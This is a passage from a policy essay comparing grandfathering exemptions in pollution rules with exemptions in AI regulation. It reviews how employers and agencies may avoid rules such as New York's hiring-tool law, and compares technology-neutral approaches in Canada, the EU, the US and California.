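New Source Review also gave owners a reason not to improve their plants. In 2000, Detroit Edison proposed replacing worn turbine blades with a newer design that would have generated more electricity from the same fuel. A regional EPA official ruled that this was a major modification, which would have ended the exemption. The company eventually agreed not to run the plant any harder than before. The hiring vendor who leaves a fault unfixed to keep an exemption under the EU's AI Act would be responding to a similar incentive.

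Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, tested how much this incentive mattered. In 1998 the EPA began to look more closely at past work on old plants, and in November 1999 the government sued seven utility companies and the Tennessee Valley Authority. This made modifying a plant without scrubbers much riskier for its owner. Owners who had already installed scrubbers, the most expensive equipment, had much less to fear, so they could serve as a comparison group.

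The study found that stricter enforcement reduced investment in the vulnerable plants but had no discernible effect on their other inputs or their emissions. An earlier draft, *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006), covered 329 plants. In one version of its analysis, capital spending fell by 6.1% between 1998 and 2002, but several other versions showed no statistically clear change. The vulnerable plants did not become less fuel-efficient, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a loss of even 1%.

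At least two things could explain why less investment did not lead to more pollution. Enforcement relaxed after 2002 and spending seemed to recover, so the plants may not have had time to deteriorate. Owners who feared a lawsuit may also have cut their emissions to avoid one. As evidence, Bialek and colleagues cite Keohane, Mansur and Voynov's *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, which linked lower emissions to the risk that the EPA would target a plant. If both happened, cleaner operation could have hidden some of the harm from poorer maintenance.

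### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they compare different policies. Gruenspecht compared stricter standards for new cars with weaker ones. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues compared an exemption with equal treatment, and Bushnell and Wolfram compared strict enforcement with lax enforcement. Only Gruenspecht's comparison directly tests whether a rule for new equipment can increase total harm. A government could read all three studies and conclude, without contradiction, that it should keep its rule for new plants, extend it to old ones and make repairs easier.

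A rule that exempts old equipment can be better than no rule and still be worse than the same rule without the exemption. *Plant vintages, grandfathering, and environmental policy* (Heutel, 2010) reports a simulation in which stricter standards reduced investment in new boilers without raising emissions. Much of the lost investment was in coal boilers, which are dirtier than those that burn oil or gas. Bialek and colleagues also report that, in Heutel's model, exempting old boilers increased both their emissions and their survival.

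Old equipment is also not always much dirtier than new. Stavins describes a study by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, who found that environmental regulation raised the average age of American power plants by over 22% between 1969 and 1983, but mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. One possible reason is that coal plants stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s. If a plant from 1965 pollutes about as much as one from 1975, keeping it does little extra harm. However, a study by Maloney and Brady in the same review concluded that delayed retirements had harmed the environment.

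Other rules can also weaken the effect. In the 1990s, the United States began requiring coal plants to hold a tradable permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. An old plant without a scrubber then had to buy more permits or reduce its emissions, although it was still exempt from New Source Review. The working paper on boilers found a smaller advantage for old boilers in states with strict sulphur rules of their own. Bushnell and Wolfram point out that utilities also have less reason to avoid expensive new plants if regulators let them recover all their costs from customers, though in practice prices often lagged behind costs.

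The draft's results on closures show how hard it is to isolate the mechanism. Generating units in counties that failed the federal ozone standard were about three times as likely to close as similar units elsewhere, even though new plants there faced stricter requirements, which should have led owners to keep their old ones. Local officials may have pressed for closures, and owners could sell the right to pollute to another firm. The tendency to close was weaker where much of the rest of the state also failed the standard, which fits the theory because a replacement would have been expensive anywhere nearby. Bushnell and Wolfram called their evidence "intriguing, but not conclusive".

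### Cigarettes and e-cigarettes

People can also go back to older products that don't last for years, such as cigarettes, which are much more harmful than e-cigarettes. If a city bans flavoured e-cigarettes but leaves cigarettes on sale, some people who would have vaped may smoke instead. Researchers disagree about how much such restrictions have raised cigarette sales.

The benefit of a flavour ban comes mainly from people who stop vaping or never start, so the condition takes a slightly different form. If q people give up nicotine because of the ban and s people smoke instead of vaping, harm rises when

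s(h_old − h_new) > q × h_new

Suppose smoking does 20 times as much harm as vaping, a ratio invented for illustration. If vaping does one unit of harm per person, each vaper who switches to cigarettes adds 19 units, and each who gives up nicotine removes one. The vaping ban then increases harm unless at least 19 vapers give up nicotine for every one who switches. If smoking were only five times as harmful, four would be enough.

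Sales figures alone can't show how many people are in each group. Cigarette sales might rise after a ban because vapers started smoking, because smokers who would have changed to vaping didn't, or because of something unrelated, such as a price cut. E-cigarette sales might fall because people quit or because they now shop in the next town. Comparing places with and without a ban helps only if their sales would otherwise have followed similar trends. The effect may also differ between teenagers and adults, since adults who vape are more likely to have smoked before. Some bans also cover menthol cigarettes, which removes one of the alternatives.

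### Who gains from an exemption

Legislators have some good reasons for granting so many exemptions, even if exemptions keep dirtier equipment in use. Adding a scrubber to an old plant usually costs more than designing a new plant with one, and owners invested under earlier rules, so changing the rules for them may be unfair. The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* answers the fairness argument by arguing that protecting investors from changes in the law may encourage them to invest too much in harmful activities that are not yet regulated.

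Stavins thinks these reasons are incomplete and adds a political explanation. If every firm in an industry must reduce its pollution, and the cheapest way is to produce less, supply falls, the price rises, and existing firms may earn more than before. Normally, new competitors would enter and bring the price back down, but a stricter standard for newcomers raises their costs and protects the extra profit. Existing firms therefore have a reason to support tough rules if the toughest ones apply only to newcomers. Firms with no plans to expand gain the most, since they won't have to build plants that meet the new standard.

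Environmental groups often support strict standards for new plants too, because such standards represent progress, at least symbolically. Huber's point about visible losses also applies to jobs, since legislators hear from workers when a factory closes but not from the people an unbuilt factory would have hired. The cost of pollution controls is also harder to see when it is part of the price of a new building. In the 1960s, Californian car owners successfully fought a requirement to fit pollution controls to cars they already owned. People who would buy a car five years later had no comparable reason to organise.

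Part of this explanation fits AI. A bank with a working scorecard gains if its newer rivals must pay for assessments that it avoids, and the Luxembourg bankers' association asked lawmakers to exclude regression from the AI Act. But even a bank without rivals would want to avoid compliance costs, and the European Central Bank gave reasons for an exclusion that were unrelated to competition. Many large firms also use both old and new systems, so they would gain from one part of a strict AI law and lose from another.

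### From boilers to software

Stavins expects exemptions for existing equipment to do the most damage where the equipment lasts a long time, because the temporary increase in harm then lasts for decades. Software doesn't wear out, and copying it costs almost nothing. A lender's scorecard may become less accurate with age, but rising repair costs won't force the lender to replace it, so it could stay in use for a long time, as a boiler can.

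If a law exempts hand-written rules or regression whatever their date, durability hardly matters, because an organisation can build a new system of the old kind whenever it likes. It is as if Congress had let companies go on building 1965 power plants. The supply of old cars is limited, so their price rises with demand, and eventually they all wear out. A shift back to older methods could grow over time, rather than fade as the shift to older cars did in Gruenspecht's forecast. Cigarettes are a closer comparison than old cars, since manufacturers still make them.

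An exemption by date covers a more limited set of systems, but it creates the problem that Detroit Edison faced. The evidence from coal plants is mildly reassuring, because owners invested less without visible loss of efficiency. However, coal plant owners have their own reason to do maintenance, since they have to buy more fuel if a plant deteriorates. A vendor whose hiring tool undervalues people with career breaks may lose nothing by leaving the tool unchanged, because most of the harm falls on the rejected applicants.

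Old software is usually much cheaper to retrofit than an old boiler. A boiler needs new machinery worth tens of millions of dollars, but a lender can test an old scorecard using its past decisions and repayment records, at least for the applicants it accepted. The cost of retrofitting is the strongest economic reason for exempting old plants, and it is a weaker reason for exempting old scorecards. In both cases, compliance costs small operators more relative to their size. Going by the ranges in the boiler working paper, a scrubber for a boiler with six and a half times the capacity cost between the same amount and about two and a half times as much, so owners of small boilers paid far more per unit of electricity. Documentation and assessment also cost almost as much for a system that makes 1,000 decisions a year as for one that makes a million. If strict AI rules do keep old methods in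 use, the effect will probably appear first in small organisations.

The comparison with pollution rules is weakest in its assumption that the old system is worse. Engineers could measure emissions from an exhaust pipe or a chimney, and they knew that a boiler without a scrubber usually emitted more sulphur than one with a scrubber. But few organisations have measured how often their older decision procedures are wrong. The British lender's examiners seem to have done worse than a learned model would have, while the staff whom Robodebt replaced did far less harm than the software. The argument that strict rules backfire depends on h_old being greater than h_new, and a legislator therefore can't assume this for software in general.

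Nobody knows how much good the rules do, either. A scrubber removes between 50% and 98% of the sulphur dioxide, depending on its type and how the owner runs it. Nobody has a similar figure for the effect of risk assessments and technical documents on a credit model's error rate. If that effect is close to zero, so is d, and a few lenders who keep a worse procedure would be enough to make the rule harmful. If checks on a powerful agent prevent it from breaking into other companies' computers, d could be very large, and the rule would be worth having even if many organisations kept using their old systems.

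## Whether organisations avoid AI rules by keeping older methods

Coal companies ran old boilers for longer partly because the law made new ones expensive. Employers and government agencies could keep old decision procedures for the same reason, but they can also avoid an AI rule in easier ways, for example by calling their software something else. New York City has regulated automated hiring tools since July 2023, long enough for researchers and state auditors to study how employers responded.

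### Four ways around a rule

Suppose an employer's recruiters score applications by hand, using a points table that a manager wrote. The employer is thinking of buying software that has learned from past hires to rank applicants, and a new law requires a yearly audit of such software. If the employer doesn't want to pay for an audit, it has four options:

- **Keep the old procedure.** The recruiters go on using the points table.
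- **Choose a simpler system.** The employer buys a program that applies points set by people, which the law doesn't cover.
- **Describe the system as outside the rule.** The employer buys the learned software and decides that the legal definition doesn't fit it. This may be correct, mistaken or dishonest.
- **Not comply.** The employer buys the software and skips the audit, perhaps without knowing that the law exists.

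An employer engages in substitution when it keeps its old procedure or chooses a simpler system instead of the new software. This can leave applicants worse off than if there were no law, but only if the method it uses does more harm than the new software would. An employer that uses the new software without auditing it deprives applicants of the law's protection, but leaves them no worse off than if there were no law.

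The remedies differ too. A city could respond to substitution by making audits cheaper or by auditing older methods as well. It would need a clearer definition to deal with misdescription, and inspectors to deal with non-compliance. But all four kinds of employer look the same to an outsider, who sees only that there is no published audit. Telling them apart takes evidence from inside the organisation:

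| Response | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Keeping the old procedure | Plans or trials of an AI system that the employer dropped because of the law |
| Choosing a simpler system | Purchase records and software versions from before and after the law |
| Describing the system as outside the rule | A demonstration of how the software works and how much recruiters rely on it |
| Not complying | Software that plainly meets the definition, with no audit or an unpublished one |

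### What New York counts as a hiring tool

Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor check their automated hiring and promotion tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that a tool is in use. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. The law sets no minimum standard, so an employer may keep using a tool that selects one group far less often than another, as long as it publishes the result.

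Whether a tool is covered depends on its technique and on how the employer uses it, both of which are defined in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The technique must produce a prediction or classification, and a computer must "at least in part" identify the inputs and their relative importance in order to improve accuracy. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the city dropped another condition from an earlier draft, which required the technique to refine its inputs and parameters through cross-validation or separate training and testing data.

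A logistic regression meets this definition if software picks the variables and estimates their weights. If people pick the variables and software estimates only the weights, a lawyer could argue either way. Nothing in the wording limits the law to deep learning, although Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) read it that way in *Auditing Work*. They are right that the definition leaves out tools whose weights people set by hand, even if somebody chose those weights to discriminate. An employer could therefore escape the law by replacing a regression's weights with similar ones chosen by its staff.

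The test of how the employer uses the tool is easier to escape. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if an employer gives 40% of the weight to a software score, 30% to a recruiter's rating and 30% to a skills test. If the employer changes the weights to 35%, 35% and 30%, the law no longer applies, because the score doesn't outweigh the recruiter's rating.

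That change may make no difference to an applicant. Someone who gets 40 out of 100 from the software and 80 on both other criteria has a total of 64 under the old weights and 66 under the new ones. If the employer interviews everyone with at least 70, the software's low score keeps this person from getting an interview under both sets of weights.

Employers judge for themselves whether they pass these tests, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that judgement. Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the test of use, arguing that employers would declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted to keep the test, and the city kept it. Groves and colleagues also interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, many of them auditors, and concluded that lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies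 considered their tools exempt.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports the largest early search for published audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers counted 18 audits, including two that employers supplied afterwards, and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

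The researchers call the lack of a visible audit "null compliance", because nobody outside the employer can tell whether it is complying. They therefore reject the conclusion that 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer without a visible audit might not use a covered tool, might not have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool is exempt. It might still be looking for an auditor, be hiding an audit it had paid for, or have complied in a place where the students didn't look. An employer with no covered tool may never have wanted one, may have decided against buying one, or may have stopped using one.

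Consumer Reports, an advocacy group, emailed employers for the study and got 26 replies. Twenty-three said the law didn't apply to them. They may have no tool of the kind the law regulates, or they may describe their tool as exempt. One other employer said it used such tools elsewhere but, because of the law, not for jobs in New York City. This is a clear case of substitution, although the study doesn't report what the employer used instead.

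There may be more such cases. In Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), the employment lawyer Michael Schulman said people had told him they were giving up AI they already used. Some of his clients worried that they would lose diverse candidates as a result, since firms in private equity and investment banking have often hired through alumni associations and word of mouth. This is second-hand evidence from one lawyer, and the employers had an interest in presenting their software as fairer than the alternative.

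Some employers also appear to have simply not complied. Several auditors interviewed for *Null Compliance*, by Groves and colleagues, said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. These clients may have feared a discrimination lawsuit more than the city's fine. Only nine of the 386 comparisons between groups in the published audits fell below regulators' four-fifths warning level, but auditors interviewed said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below it. The difference may arise because employers with good results are more likely to publish.

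Employers who fear a bad audit result could also abandon their most biased tools, which would be good if their recruiters are less biased. Nobody can tell from the published audits whether they are, because no law requires employers to publish the same figures for human reviewers.

Switching to hand-set weights would be the hardest response to detect, because an employer that did so could truthfully say it has no covered tool, and so could an employer that had never considered using one.

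### The state's audit of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city officials reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

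These figures show how carelessly the city checked, but they don't measure how many employers avoided the law. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies were on lists of employers that had published audits. An employer that kept its old procedure, declared its tool exempt or ignored the law would not have been on those lists.

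The city told Columbia News Service in September 2024 that it had received no complaints, but that isn't reassuring either. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the responsible department. Applicants are also unlikely to complain if they don't know that software rejected them.

The city replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It agreed to most of the recommendations, including wider use of interviews and tool demonstrations, which could reveal whether an employer had misdescribed its software. It refused to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. The city is therefore still unlikely to examine the employers that published nothing.

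Weak enforcement also makes New York a poor place to look for employers returning to older methods to avoid the rules. Fines can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 a year and an employer has a 1% chance of paying the full year's fine (both figures are invented). The expected fine is about $5,500, so an employer that cares only about money would ignore the law rather than pay for an audit, and would give up the tool only if it was worth less than $5,500 a year. With a 10% chance, the expected fine would be about $55,000. Ignoring the law would then cost more than obeying it, and employers that valued the tool at less than $20,000 a year would have a reason to return to older methods. Better enforcement could therefore lead more employers to return to older methods even as it reduced non-compliance.

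### Australian agencies and rules learned from data

Since 2024, Australia's federal government has required most of its agencies to publish a statement about how they use AI, and an agency that uses none can say so. A missing statement is therefore much easier to interpret than a missing audit in New York. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) searched the websites of 173 agencies in November 2025 and found statements for 101. The other 72 had not complied, unless they had published the information under another title.

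The statements are less informative about older methods. Only 41 of the 101 define AI. Agencies consistently leave out rule-based systems because these don't "infer" their outputs, which is also the test in the EU's AI Act. The Australian Taxation Office, for example, says it doesn't consider "rules-based analytics" to be AI.

Pan and colleagues object that this leaves two different kinds of rules unreported. Suppose a tax official decides from experience that the office should check any work travel claim above A$5,000, and a programmer writes that rule into an ordinary program. Software then searches 100,000 past returns and finds that claims above A$4,730 from people in certain jobs are often wrong, so a programmer writes that threshold into another ordinary program. Both programs apply a fixed rule, but the second rule could carry over a bias from the past returns, for instance if inspectors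 used to check some occupations much more often than others. An agency that looks only at how the finished programs run would report neither rule.

Pan and colleagues present this as a gap in the reporting system and don't show that any agency has used it to hide a learned model. Still, a shift to simpler-looking software would not show up in the statements. The New South Wales survey has the same ambiguity, because its researchers classed systems described as "automated decision trees" as not AI. People can write a decision tree or software can learn one from data, and a one-line description doesn't always make clear which.

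Bello y Villarino and colleagues, who carried out that survey, warn that regulating only AI could give agencies "perverse incentives not to modernise". An official who replaces a rule-based system with a learned one must complete a risk assessment and may face outside scrutiny, even if the new system gives better results. The researchers add that officials have a similar reason to avoid classifying simple machine learning as AI, although under the state's guidance they should include doubtful cases.

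The warning is reasonable, but a survey of the systems in use at one time can't show whether agencies acted on these incentives. The strength of the incentive also depends on what the rules require. The median Australian transparency statement is 498 words long, and hardly any agency would turn down a useful system to avoid writing that much. A duty to test the system and submit it to outside review would deter agencies more. Agencies may also avoid AI for other reasons. Services Australia, which pays benefits, states that it does not use AI to process claims, but after Robodebt a benefits agency might well be cautious about automation even without these rules.

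### Fast adoption and the cost of compliance

AI is spreading faster than one might expect if AI rules strongly discouraged organisations from changing their methods. *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America* (Malik, 2025) used US Census Bureau data to estimate that about 7% of American firms were using AI in early 2025, with the share rising. A later survey of corporate executives by Baslandze and colleagues, summarised in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), found that more than half of firms had invested in AI by 2025–2026. Both surveys suggest strong interest in AI, but they used different questions and samples, so the gap between their figures doesn't show a sevenfold increase.

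These figures are weak evidence against the idea that firms keep older methods to avoid AI rules, because a firm that drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts as an AI user even if it still scores job applicants by hand. Rules like New York's apply only to particular decisions. Firms may also keep old methods for reasons unrelated to regulation. *From the firm- to the application-level* describes a French study in which firms were more likely to adopt AI for the first time if they already had data security systems and had trained staff in information technology. A small firm without either might keep using its points table regardless of the law.

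A simple calculation shows which organisations have most reason to avoid a rule. Switching to a new system pays if

N × g > C

where N is the number of decisions a year, g is the organisation's gain from each decision and C is the yearly cost of complying. Take a compliance cost of £20,000, an invented figure. If a lender's examiners earn it £50 per applicant and a learned rule would earn 21% more, close to Dobbie and colleagues' estimate, the gain is about £10.50, and switching pays for any lender with more than about 1,900 applicants a year. But if the lender already has a good scorecard, a learned model might add only 50p per applicant, and the lender would need more than 40,000.

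Small organisations are therefore most likely to avoid the rules by keeping an old procedure when it is nearly as good as the new one, as with the two scorecards built from the same records. This is mildly reassuring, because keeping such a procedure does little extra harm.

This is only partly reassuring, because g leaves out what applicants would gain. An employer with 200 good candidates for one job loses little if its points table wrongly rejects some of them, so even a modest compliance cost could lead it to keep the table. The most harmful substitution would happen in cases like this, and an estimate of compliance costs alone isn't enough to determine how common they are.

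### Measuring a change of method

The evidence from New York and Australia makes substitution plausible but doesn't measure it. Researchers could measure it by comparing organisations covered by a rule with similar organisations that aren't, before and after the rule takes effect. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) uses this design to study state laws on AI in campaigns. It compares candidates' use of AI-generated content after their state's law took effect with use in the same state before the law, and with use by candidates in other states in the same year. This accounts for lasting differences between states and for changes that affect the whole country.

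For hiring, researchers could record what share of employers use learned software to rank applicants for jobs in New York City and for similar jobs elsewhere. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in New York City | 30% | 36% | +6 points |
| Similar jobs elsewhere | 30% | 44% | +14 points |

The estimated effect of the law is 6 − 14 = −8 percentage points. Use of the software rose in New York, but by this estimate eight in every hundred employers went without software they would otherwise have used. Figures on overall adoption would not show this. The estimate assumes that use would have grown equally in both places without the law. Researchers could check this assumption by seeing whether use grew equally in earlier years.

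Hiring is harder to study than campaigning, because campaign material is public and screening software is not. If researchers relied on employers' own descriptions, they would mistake relabelled software for software that employers had stopped using. Software vendors' records would be better, since vendors know which customers cancelled, which switched off the ranking for New York jobs and which changed nothing. To study government agencies, researchers would need lists of all automated systems, including simple ones, but such lists are scarce. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State (2026). After auditing four state agencies, the state's Comptroller said there was no inventory, according to BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State*.

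New York's council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, so some employers may have changed their plans well before it took effect in July 2023. A fair "before" measurement would have to predate those changes. In the EU, researchers can still record which procedures lenders and employers use before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. They would have to allow for firms that adopt AI early to qualify for the date-based exemption, because this could make AI use jump just before the deadline and stall afterwards.

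Counting the employers that changed method would not show whether applicants were better or worse off. Researchers could test this by sending employers pairs of invented applications that differ only in a name suggesting the applicant's sex or race, and comparing the gap in responses before and after the law. If the gap grew among employers that had gone back to older methods but not among the others, the law probably did some of the harm its critics fear.

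## Rules that ignore the technique, and mixed designs

An employer in New York can avoid the city's hiring law by having staff set a scorecard's weights by hand. A technology-neutral rule would still apply, because it depends on what a system does or the harm it can cause. Several governments already have neutral or nearly neutral rules, which differ in how many older procedures they cover and how much they require.

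### What neutrality means

Lawmakers often call for technology neutrality without agreeing on what it means. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, examined it as a policy slogan with several possible meanings, and Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, observed that its supporters use the term in different senses.

Technology neutrality can mean that a law has the same goals whatever the technique, so that a borrower has equal protection whether a decision comes from an official, a scorecard or an AI agent. It can also mean that a law affects every technique equally and doesn't cost the users of one far more than the users of another. In telecoms, it often means that the state favours no technique. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) describe the European version as a limit on regulators, who should let the market decide which technologies succeed. They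 add that nobody can tell whether a policy is neutral without an economic analysis of its effects. Neutrality can also describe wording that lasts because it names no technique that might become obsolete.

These aims can conflict. A law requiring every lender to publish its model's weights would name no technique and could last for decades. A lender with a scorecard could comply in an afternoon, but a lender with a neural network would have to publish millions of numbers that help nobody, so in practice the law would favour scorecards. To protect both lenders' applicants equally, the law would probably have to require different things of each lender. The EU's AI Act combines these aims differently. Its definition lists no techniques, which should help it last, but it still exempts hand-written rules because of how people made them.

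Lawmakers can also choose what a law covers separately from what it requires. For example, a law can cover every procedure used to make loan decisions and still require extra tests for those that learn from data.

### Canada's directive

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019 and applies to about 97 federal institutions. It defines an automated decision system as any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", and its examples include rules-based systems and regression as well as neural networks. The directive covers a system even if an official makes the final decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers software that only gives the official a score or a case summary. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests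 that the definition may also extend to AI agents.

The guide excludes software that applies clear criteria from a statute, such as a minimum age of 18. It also excludes systems that "automate calculations", so a department that wanted to avoid the directive could have argued that Robodebt was exempt because averaging a year's income is a calculation. The better reading is that the directive would have covered Robodebt, because no statute required the Australian government to average income and the software replaced staff who had investigated each case.

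Before launching a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. At every level, it must test for bias, check its data, monitor results and tell people how to challenge a decision. It must also consult its lawyers from the concept stage and check that the results comply with the programme's own legislation. These last two duties address the legal fault in Robodebt, which the usual AI duties don't cover. Australian officials did have legal advice, however, and concealed it. From Level II, the department must have an outside expert review the system and publish the findings. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.

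The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Departments answer the assessment's questions themselves. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points and those about effects on people up to 52, but those about the algorithm are worth only 15. Level III starts at a score of 51%.

Suppose a benefits system scores 80 points on everything except its algorithm. If the algorithm is a simple rule that adds no points, the total is 47% and the system may decide cases alone. If it is an opaque model that adds all 15 points, the total is 56% and a person must make the final decision. The technique therefore partly affects the duties, though not whether the directive applies. The department can offset this by describing its safeguards. If its answers to 41 further questions earn at least 80% of the available points,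 the tool deducts 15% from the risk score, which lowers the opaque model's total to 48%.

Departments using the tool are also told to choose the lowest-scoring option for any question they can't answer. A department that knows little about a new agent may therefore get a lower score than one that has studied the agent and found problems. The precautionary case for checking new systems supports the opposite result.

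The evidence of compliance is patchy. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a question in parliament, lists seven published assessments. Three were for systems that used no AI, including one that automated the review of simple applications under an emergency scheme for Ukrainians. A rule limited to AI would not have covered these three. All seven systems were rated Level II, the highest level at which software may decide alone. The ratings may be accurate, but departments score their own systems, so outsiders have reason to be careful with the results.

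The immigration department said it had published more assessments than any other. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments should be on the government's open data portal, "and some are". The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official confirm each system's compliance in a signed report. The stated aim was to "increase and verify" compliance, which suggests that the Secretariat wasn't sure how many departments were complying.

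Canada's public register of federal AI systems can't settle the matter, because it lists AI systems whether or not they affect decisions about people and may omit rule-based systems that the directive covers. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) studied the register's 409 entries from 42 institutions and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. They worry that attention to language models hides older scoring systems that still shape decisions. The system that draws on the most collections of personal information (28) is a border agency tool that uses approximate matching to flag high-risk travellers and goods.

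The directive exempts systems from before April 2020 until a department significantly modifies them, for instance by using them on a new group of people.

### Four other rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human review and contest the result. The idea of regulating automated decisions has lasted through several generations of software. Privacy Laws & Business's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) notes that the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, already did so.

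The word "solely" weakens Article 22, because a lender could add an employee who approves whatever the software suggests. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can apply whether the score comes from a regression or a neural network, so it can cover a manual scorecard that the AI Act may exempt.

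Article 22 gives rights to individuals but doesn't itself require anyone to test a system's accuracy before launch. But it already applies, while the AI Act's high-risk duties don't start until December 2027. Morgan Lewis's *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) reminds employers that they must also comply with Article 22.

An American health rule covers even simpler procedures. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes, and in 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied it to "patient care decision support tools". These include paper flowcharts for deciding which patients to treat first, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. The rule's text, in a copy from the policy archive AGORA, also requires hospitals and other covered organisations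 to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or another protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

The rule's coverage of non-automated tools includes formulas as well as paper flowcharts. The law firm Epstein Becker Green, in *HHS Extends the Antidiscrimination Provisions of the Affordable Care Act*, calls this coverage largely symbolic because few such tools remain in use. That may be true of flowcharts, but for years American laboratories estimated kidney function with an equation that a doctor could have worked out on a calculator. It multiplied the result by about 1.16 if the patient was Black. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got about 21, which was too high to start earning time on the transplant waiting list because the cutoff was 20.

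Organisations had to comply with the duties on these tools by May 2025. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported that HHS had removed several compliance resources and that its enforcement plans were unclear. In October 2025, a court struck down parts of the 2024 rule. According to HHS (2026), the ruling concerned gender identity, and a Federal Register notice (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force. The duties on decision tools therefore appear to have survived, but it is uncertain how actively HHS will enforce them.

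The American model risk guidance for banks is only partly neutral, because it covers both manual and machine-learned scorecards but leaves out simple arithmetic, most hand-written rules and AI agents. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the guidance also covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. When the regulators issued it, the OCC withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit-scoring models. The guidance is only advisory and is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets.

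California's privacy regulator has written rules for businesses that use automated decision-making technology in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans. The rules cover any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. A spreadsheet is exempt unless it does this. An employer can avoid the rules by involving a person who knows how to interpret the output, considers it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

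Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to give people notice, explain on request how the technology reached its decision, and let them opt out or, in some cases, appeal the decision to a person. It is too early for evidence of compliance. The rules also exclude much of the data that lenders use, because federal financial privacy law covers it.

### The case against neutrality

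Neutral rules can cover too much. A law on "any system that supports a decision about a person" would apply to a teacher's spreadsheet of exam marks. Canada deals with this by excluding systems that do clerical work or apply clear statutory criteria, and by requiring little at Level I. Each exclusion creates a new boundary that can be disputed, as the exclusion for calculations shows. But whether software replaces someone's judgement is at least more closely related to the harm than whether it "infers".

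Critics also worry that regulators will have too many systems to check. Of the 113 government systems that researchers could classify fully in the New South Wales survey, 50 were AI and 49 carried a potentially elevated risk. A regulator that examined every risky system would have about as much work as one that examined every AI system, and well over twice as much as one that examined only the 20 risky AI systems. Somebody would also have to sort all 113 first, and the survey's two raters often disagreed about risk. A neutral law is therefore practical only if most systems need no more than a short form.

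Broad coverage tends to produce vague duties. "Reasonable efforts" can apply to a flowchart and a neural network, but a small clinic can't work out from the phrase which test to run on either. The usual solution is to put the general duty in the law and the tests in guidance for each technique, which officials can update faster than a statute. The guidance must have some force, though. The American bank guidance is fairly detailed, but a bank can disregard it.

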